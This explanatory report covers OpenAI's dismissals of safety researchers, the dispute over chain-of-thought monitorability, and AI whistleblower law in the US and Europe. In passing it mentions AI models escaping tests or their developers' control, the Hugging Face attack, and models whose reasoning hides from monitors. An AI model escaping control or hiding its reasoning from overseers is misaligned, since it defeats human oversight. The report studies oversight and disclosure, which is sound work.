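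Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies, and sent it to members of the board after a security incident. He said OpenAI formally warned him for that and, when it fired him, told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

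In both accounts, he gave a document to outsiders. They differ on whether it was confidential, which an independent reader of the document could judge, and on why OpenAI dismissed him for it. His apparent loyalties are a third possible motive. Woo and Palazzolo described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

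### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak and Balesni were also trying to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Some newer designs let a model do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni and others wrote a proposal in August for AI companies to agree not to build such models. Balesni says he discussed it with a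 board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first.

METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the attack, so Korbak was also in touch with him, on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

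On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. About a week after those meetings, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

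The researchers say that OpenAI gave them its reasons only verbally, and that the reasons differed:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
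- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, went to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In it they denied being the source of The Information's article, which they said had undermined their efforts to limit models that nobody can monitor. They wrote that Korbak had followed the rules in place while OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation, and that Balesni had checked with his managers. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

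The letter asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models, to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts, and to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors. It also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that "conduct that was considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal, but they did not claim that OpenAI had fired them for raising safety concerns. On social media, however, Korbak wrote that he believed he was fired because of his warnings about monitoring, and Balesni wrote that they had lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

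OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said they generally keep employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once.

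### What is agreed and what is disputed

| Issue | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Working with METR was part of Korbak's job | Whether anyone shared confidential information or went beyond their permission | The messages and documents they sent, and any written permission |
| Signal | Korbak and Balesni used it with Greenblatt, with disappearing messages | Whether this broke a rule that staff knew about | The policy and its date, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same |
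| The executive's email | Wang had access to it, and OpenAI has no complaint about the access itself | Whether she opened one email by accident or misused the access repeatedly | The email system's records and her requests to IT |
| Other misconduct | Nothing | Whether there was any; OpenAI says there was, and the three say nobody has explained it to them | The investigators' report |
| Motive | All three had pressed for more caution | Whether that influenced the decision | Messages between the people who decided, and a comparison with similar breaches by less critical staff |

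Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI. The Information's article gave it an ordinary reason to investigate, and OpenAI had put up with a lot of criticism from these researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a post Balesni wrote while working at OpenAI, which put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so signing it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI fired these three.

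The disappearing messages could have been a problem for OpenAI because a group of state attorneys general had demanded in August that it preserve all communications relevant to the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If Korbak's messages to Greenblatt concerned the attack, deleting them may have made it harder for OpenAI to comply. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the dismissals in its statement of 9 October. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also erased some of the evidence that might have cleared him.

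Other evidence favours the researchers. All three had worked on the kind of outside scrutiny that can embarrass a company, and OpenAI dismissed them together without giving written reasons. The attorneys general had also asked the company to protect employees from retaliation. If the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it could presumably publish them without naming anyone.

Both sides could be partly right, since a company may find a real breach and then punish it more harshly because the person is a nuisance. Even if the researchers broke a rule, their criticism may have played a part in their firing. The best test is whether OpenAI also fired people who broke the same rules but had not criticised it. The firings could also have a less sinister explanation. Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according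 to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### What happened next

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and that it would soon announce more partnerships. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. So OpenAI had not abandoned outside assessment, though a pilot falls short of the continuing, employee-like access the researchers had asked for.

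On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

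The Democrats' letter also said that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cited The New York Times, the executives answered that OpenAI needed quick testing to keep its releases on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its answer to an earlier letter from Casar. If the account is accurate, the two employees used the proper internal route and were right, but their warnings did not prevent the attack. Staff who know this have less reason to risk raising concerns themselves.

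### How an unexplained dismissal silences others

Suppose an engineer at a lab holds $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 1% chance the company will fire her if she speaks frankly to an outside assessor. Her expected loss is $20,000. The company then dismisses three colleagues without saying why. She thinks it 80% likely that they did something seriously wrong, in which case her own risk is still 1%. But she sees a 20% chance that the company was punishing frankness, which would raise her risk to 10%. Her overall risk is now 2.8%, so her expected loss has almost tripled to $56,000, even though she thinks the company was probably right to dismiss them.

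If the company had said, for example, that the three had emailed design documents to a competitor, she would know how to stay safe. Without a stated reason, she may avoid everything they were known to have done, including working with METR, talking to other companies and using Signal. Some of that is useful safety work. Outside assessors also depend on what staff tell them, and Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

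Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, and OpenAI says that highly critical debates still happen there every day. The firings did not silence everyone, since less than eight weeks later Axios found more than two dozen sources for its story about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. But frightened employees might well talk to a reporter who will keep their names secret while saying less at work, where colleagues could act on their concerns. OpenAI could measure part of the effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised under their own names before and after October.

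### The case for saying little

AI labs do have secrets worth protecting. A description of how a model escaped a test could help an attacker, and the design of a powerful model could help a less careful competitor. The Free Press Journal notes that, weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Anthropic gives METR's staff wide access to its systems but does not let employees share model designs with METR, because it thinks designs are especially likely to leak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also thought the leak to The Information had done harm.

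A company that lets staff decide which secrets are safe to share will eventually lose some important ones. It also cannot exempt critics from its rules, because anyone who expected to be fired could then gain protection by criticising the company first.

Privacy is another good reason for an employer to say little about a dismissal. Publicly accusing a named person may ruin their career and lead to a defamation claim. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The public learned of a damaging allegation about her but could not tell whether it was true or was the real reason for her dismissal.

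But secrecy also protects a company that has behaved badly. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done, and that this made the company look worse when he repeated it. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should give no details to the next person it dismisses, whether or not the dismissal is fair.

### What a company could publish

A lab could explain a good deal without revealing secrets or accusing anyone in public. It could start with the rule, the date it took effect, and examples of what staff may tell an outside safety organisation and which apps they may use. The researchers asked for rules like these, which would help the remaining staff even if the lab said nothing more about the people it had fired.

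The lab could also give each dismissed employee a written explanation, with secrets removed, and let them publish it. The employee would then decide how much privacy to give up. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, so doing this would not override his wishes. If he then kept the explanation private, outsiders could reasonably give his account less weight.

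When a dispute depends on confidential evidence, the lab could let an independent lawyer examine the file and publish yes-or-no answers to a few fixed questions: whether the rule existed before the alleged breach, whether the evidence shows a breach, and whether the company has treated similar breaches the same way. The lawyer could do this without describing a model's design or the contents of an email. The answers would be more credible if someone other than the executives who made the decision chose the lawyer.

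A lab could also publish each year how many people it had dismissed for mishandling information and how many of them had recently raised a safety concern. Suppose eight of the twenty people dismissed had raised one, compared with a tenth of all staff. That would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove retaliation, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more often and so have more chances to break the rules. A fair comparison would be with other staff who deal with outsiders just as much.

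## Which laws protect an employee who reports a danger?

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. An employee who loses their job after raising a safety concern usually has a claim only if a statute makes their report a protected disclosure, meaning one the employer may not punish. Congress has passed such statutes industry by industry. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, cites those covering railway workers and food company staff. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, so staff at AI labs depend on general laws and on the laws of the state or country they work in.

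### General American law

Three general laws matter most to staff at AI labs: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the fraud at the energy company Enron; the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed after the 2008 financial crisis; and California's general whistleblower statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives reports under both federal acts.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Dodd-Frank (2010) | California Labor Code, section 1102.5 |
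|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Employees who report to the SEC | Employees in any industry |
| What they may report | Suspected fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A possible breach of securities law | A suspected breach of any federal, state or local law |
| To whom | A supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress | The SEC | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate |
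| Anonymously? | Yes, to the board's audit committee, about accounting | Yes | The attorney general's hotline keeps callers' names confidential |
| Remedy for retaliation | Job back, lost pay, damages | Job back, double the lost pay, legal costs | Job back, lost pay, damages; a penalty of up to $10,000 |

Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley overlap, but an employee can lose protection under one of them by telling the wrong person first. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who tells only her manager that the company is deceiving investors, and is fired the next day, has no claim under that act. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover her report to the manager, but she has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor.

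Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. An employee who reports anonymously and then loses their job has to show that the company knew, or at least suspected, who sent the report.

Another securities rule, the SEC's Rule 21F-17, applies even before anyone has reported anything. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the Commission about a possible securities violation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that a company can break the rule just by putting a restrictive clause in a contract, even if the clause never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

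The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024 relied on this rule. Luskin lists their allegations in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI's agreements allegedly made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC could test most of these allegations by reading the contracts, without deciding why OpenAI had treated anyone badly. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities, so a contract that stopped staff from telling a health agency about a dangerous model would not break it.

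California's general statute covers far more subjects, and most leading American labs have their headquarters in the state. The statute also forbids company policies that prevent employees from reporting violations. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, California law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. The statute's main weakness is that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe somebody broke a law.

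### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 applied to Anthropic even while it was private, because private companies can also defraud the people who buy their shares. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its staff gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley. If they report suspected fraud to a manager and Anthropic retaliates, they now have a federal claim. Its board's audit committee must also have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting.

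Sarbanes-Oxley protects some people who do not work for a listed company itself, though this took years to establish. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

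A listed company also makes many more formal statements to investors, and an employee who knows that a safety statement is false can report it as a possible securities violation. But a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous, and agrees that the prospectus describes the danger accurately, has nothing to report under securities law.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the first American law written partly to protect people who report dangers from advanced AI. It also requires labs to disclose safety information. The law protects any employee who reports that a lab has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its published safety framework. If the danger breaks no law, it protects only a "covered employee" who reports it.

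SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that courts could read this broadly or narrowly. The definition of an incident includes the theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property, so on a broad reading an engineer who protects the company's computers might qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team would, or even just its members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer outside that team who sees an alarming test result cannot be sure of being covered.

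Contractors are less protected. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The bill's author narrowed the protections in the final weeks of bargaining with industry, and an analysis for the California Legislature records that contractors were removed. Some contractors may still be able to argue that they are employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), written for employers, suggests that AI developers check their contractors' practices too, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible for the same worker.

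The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

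- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives would not count, however many people the explosives could kill. A model that a criminal directed to attack a hospital's computers would not count either, because a human would be in charge. LawAI adds that a model could risk causing hundreds of deaths in separate accidents without meeting the "single incident" requirement. The law also doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk must be, so a researcher who sees a 1% chance of a disaster has to guess whether it qualifies.

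SB 53 might not have protected the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI punished them. If it had, they would have had to show either that they had good reason to expect an attack that could hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, or that they reasonably suspected a breach of SB 53. The second could have been difficult because OpenAI's current framework mostly covers models that it releases, not those under internal testing.

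Under SB 53, employees may take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside assessors such as METR, so it gives no clear protection to a researcher who tells METR about a danger, even if METR is on site at the lab's invitation.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and what it has done, so it needs a way to reply without learning who they are. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This should make it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel,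 while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel properly, have their identity exposed, and still have no claim.

The remedies are stronger than the definitions. An employee who sues must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak. A successful employee can recover legal fees. By contrast, the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a company with billions in revenue.

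### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. The omission matters less because New York's general labour law already protects employees in every industry who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. The labour law also covers former employees and individual contractors, and a danger to one person can be enough.

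An employee in New York can report a danger to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally try to alert the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger. The law creates no anonymous channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek their job back, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. Illinois also protects employees who report dangers that break no law, and LawAI notes that a "good faith belief" is enough for protection there.

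An AI researcher in New York may therefore be better protected by a law written for every workplace than a researcher in San Francisco is by a law written for AI.

### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive, which each member state puts into its own law, protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report.

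The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has its own reporting tool. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. None of the American laws above gives them that right. Member states decide whether authorities must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as anyone else. If an employer punishes someone after they report, it must prove that it had a different reason, and national law must provide compensation.

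The directive does not cover every danger that is legal, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a researcher who saw a lab ignore such a risk could often describe that as a breach of the Act. Location is a bigger obstacle. A lab employee in Dublin can use Irish law, but one in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

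Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if no law has been broken. They can normally tell their employer or a regulator, but may go to the press only under stricter conditions. The law gives them no general right to anonymity. An employment tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit, and a contract cannot take these rights away.

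### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would remove many of these differences between states. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

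Under the bill, employees could report a danger to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with power to act. The bill creates no anonymous channel. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could win their job back, double their lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

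In July 2026 two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill but found gaps in it. The most serious may come from the words "appropriately respond", which would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does.

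They also want to cover breaches of state laws on AI. Without that change, a researcher who reported that a lab had broken its own safety framework, which is illegal in California, might have no federal protection unless there was also a serious danger. The bill also leaves out people whom the lab doesn't pay, such as an evaluator employed by an organisation like METR, who may see more of the lab's test results than most of its staff.

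Other gaps concern pressures that are especially strong at AI companies. The bill doesn't mention shares, and courts disagree about whether "back pay" includes them. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer was out of work for a year, double her full pay would be about $1.1 million, but double her salary alone would be about $557,000. If she had also lost $2 million in unvested shares, the smaller award would cover little more than a quarter of that loss. Many researchers also need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States, so they could have to leave the country if they were dismissed.

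The analysis recommends further changes:

- a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, modelled on Rule 21F-17;
- a presumption of retaliation for 90 days after a report, as in California;
- court orders to protect whistleblowers while their cases continue;
- protection for going public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent;
- fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and criminal penalties for individuals.

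A fine of 1% of revenue would be at least $332 million for Anthropic, based on the first nine months of 2026. That would deter retaliation far better than a $10,000 fine, though it seems excessive for a single unfair performance review.

The bill has wide support but has not become law. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

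If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change won't necessarily hurt its chances, but Grassley will no longer be in the majority.

Another federal bill could weaken existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, which was in a House committee in the autumn, would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If that cancelled SB 53's disclosure duties, California's employees could no longer claim protection for reporting a breach of them. According to a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors,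 more protective state laws would survive, so the effect depends on the final wording.

### Four employees, five sets of rules

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical lab whose safety test shows that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage if someone makes some effort to get round its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model.

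Suppose the lab is listed on an American stock exchange and subject to SB 53. A safety researcher and a contractor each report the hidden result to the authorities. An engineer tells the SEC that the lab misled its investors, and a fourth employee complains to a manager that the company's mission has become empty words. The table shows whether each would be protected. The answers in the state and European columns are for people who work there.

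| Who reports what | California | New York | US securities law | EU | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher: hidden test failure | Yes, because the lab misstated the results | Yes | Only if it may also have misled investors | Yes, if it may breach the AI Act | Yes, if the lab's response was inadequate |
| Contractor: the same failure | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Uncertain, and only for suspected fraud | Yes, if it may breach the AI Act | Same as the researcher, if the lab pays them |
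| Engineer: investors misled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it may breach EU financial rules | Yes, if the fraud relates to AI development or use |
| Employee: empty mission | No | No | No | No | No |

In California, the researcher is protected only because the lab was dishonest about the test result. The expected damage is far below $1 billion, so the danger alone would not qualify under SB 53. If the lab had published the result truthfully and released the model anyway, she might have nothing to report under that law, even though the public would face the same attacks. In New York she could still report the danger.

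An employee who complains that the company has lost its idealism may be right and still have no legal protection. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too vague for anyone to show that the company has abandoned it, and a loss of idealism is not a specific danger. American labour law does protect employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, but a complaint about a company's purpose usually concerns neither.

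The same employee might gain protection by reporting a fact behind the complaint. Instead of the opinion "We no longer care about safety," they could report that "our framework required a review before this release, and we skipped it." That describes a possible breach of SB 53, which any employee in California can report to the attorney general. Some employees will have no such fact to report because they object to a lawful choice, such as putting more staff on products and fewer on research. The company can legally dismiss them for saying so.

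### Should the law protect reports of lawful dangers?

The main argument for protecting employees who report a danger without identifying a violation is that the law often takes years to catch up with new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether it and its successors were legal. An AI researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model may have days before its release, and is unlikely to know whether a statute covers it. If she has to identify a violation before she is protected, she may wait until somebody has been hurt.

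Protecting an employee who reports a danger also puts little burden on a company that does not want to punish her. The federal bill would not stop a lab from releasing a model or require it to run any tests. New York has applied a similar standard to every industry since 2022, which makes it hard to argue that companies cannot operate under one.

Employers have good reason to worry about trade secrets, though. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a competitor's most valuable research by hiring one of its employees. Most of the American laws remove much of this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company.

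Protection against dismissal does not remove the employee's legal risk. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who includes secret test data in a report about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected against dismissal but still risk a lawsuit over the data. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law expressly closes this gap.

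Employers also worry that staff could become impossible to manage, because anyone expecting a bad performance review could file a safety report first. A 90-day presumption in the employee's favour might lead a cautious manager to put off a justified dismissal, even of someone careless with model weights. Greenberg Traurig recommends that employers review every adverse action against covered employees, which takes time and adds legal fees.

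The laws limit this problem but don't eliminate it. An employee needs reasonable cause for the report, and SB 53 lets a company discipline people for unrelated conduct. A manager who recorded an employee's poor work before the report arrived should be able to defend the decision to discipline them. These worries are therefore a better reason to be careful with presumptions and large fines than to deny protection to employees who report dangers that break no law.

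Protection for going public is harder to justify, because nobody can take back a secret after a newspaper prints it. Gitau and colleagues would grant it when an employee has already reported the problem and nobody has acted, when the danger is imminent, or when official routes would be futile. The last condition relies heavily on the employee's judgement. Without any such right, though, an employee whom the authorities ignore must either stay silent or speak without protection.

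## How can a critic prove they work at a lab without being identified?

An employee who goes public without clear legal protection has a strong reason to withhold their name. But anyone can claim to work at an AI lab, so readers will want some proof, and almost any proof also gives the employer clues about who the critic is.

### How each detail shrinks the field

The anonymity set is the group of people who could be the source. A critic on a team of 60 at a company with 4,000 staff could shrink that group to five by describing a meeting that five people attended.

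| What the critic reveals | People it could be | Chance for each, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| She works at the company | 4,000 | 0.025% |
| She is on a particular team | 60 | 1.7% |
| She attended a particular meeting | 5 | 20% |

Details that seem harmless can identify a critic just as easily when combined. If a lab has 4,000 staff, of whom a fifth joined more than three years ago, a tenth work in London and a twentieth trained as physicists, someone who mentions all three facts about herself is probably one of about four people (4,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/20). *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

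The employer may also have reason to suspect some people more than others. If one of the five at the meeting argued against the decision, and her managers think she is four times as likely to be the source as each of the others, they will put the chance that it was her at 50%. They could also act without being sure by taking all five off sensitive projects, which would punish four people who had said nothing.

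The details that make a critic convincing are often the ones that endanger her. Someone who says only that she works at the company could be on the catering team, whereas someone who attended the meeting is in a position to know what happened there. A good method proves that the critic belongs to the group of 4,000 and lets her decide how much more to reveal.

| Method | Who learns the name | What readers have to trust | What can leak |
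|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous signature on an open letter | The organisers, briefly | That the organisers checked properly | Email records; copies of the list |
| Reporter or lawyer | One or two people | That person's honesty and care | Phone records; details in the story |
| Ring signature | Nobody | That the keys belong to real employees | Clues in the message |
| Proof of a company login | Nobody | The login provider and the software | The employer's login records |

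### Open letters

The organisers of an open letter can ask each signer for a message from a work address or a photo of a company badge. After checking this evidence, they list the person as "Anonymous" beside the employer's name and delete the evidence. Engadget reported that all the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter on military uses of AI, were verified current employees of Google or OpenAI. The letter's organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

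A work email shows that someone controls an account at the company, but it passes through the company's mail system, which probably keeps a record. A photo of a staff badge avoids that record but is easier to fake, and it shows the organisers the critic's name and face.

Signers also have to trust that the organisers deleted everything, including backups. EthSystems' *Resilient Civic Participation*, which proposes a more private kind of petition, warns that whoever holds a list of signers can make signing dangerous. In a related specification, EthSystems adds that whoever checks that people are eligible to sign faces pressure to disclose names. Prompt deletion helps because a court cannot obtain a list that no longer exists. Organisers who wait until they receive a legal demand for the list may break the law by deleting it.

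Deleting the evidence makes the count harder to check later. The public helps check named signatures, since a professor who finds her name on a letter she never signed will complain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes open letters on AI, marks a signature as verified only after contacting the person or finding a public statement that they signed. A fake anonymous signature names nobody who could complain. Before deleting the evidence, organisers could ask an independent person to check a random sample. If 13 of 267 anonymous signatures were fake, a sample of 50 would miss all 13 only about 6% of the time.

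Signing as "Anonymous, Anthropic" is fairly safe. When *Pacing the Frontier* came out, LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes, and at least 5,000 of them had not signed by name that day. A similar label would protect a signer much less at a start-up with 20 employees, especially if 15 of them had signed by name.

### Why did fewer people hide their names on the second letter?

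About half of the first 450 or so signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its launch day, and 267 of them (about 24%) withheld their names, according to the saved copy of the list.

The employers' attitudes may explain the difference. The first letter urged Google and OpenAI to refuse a powerful customer, while Anthropic's chief executive signed the second. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the second letter, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

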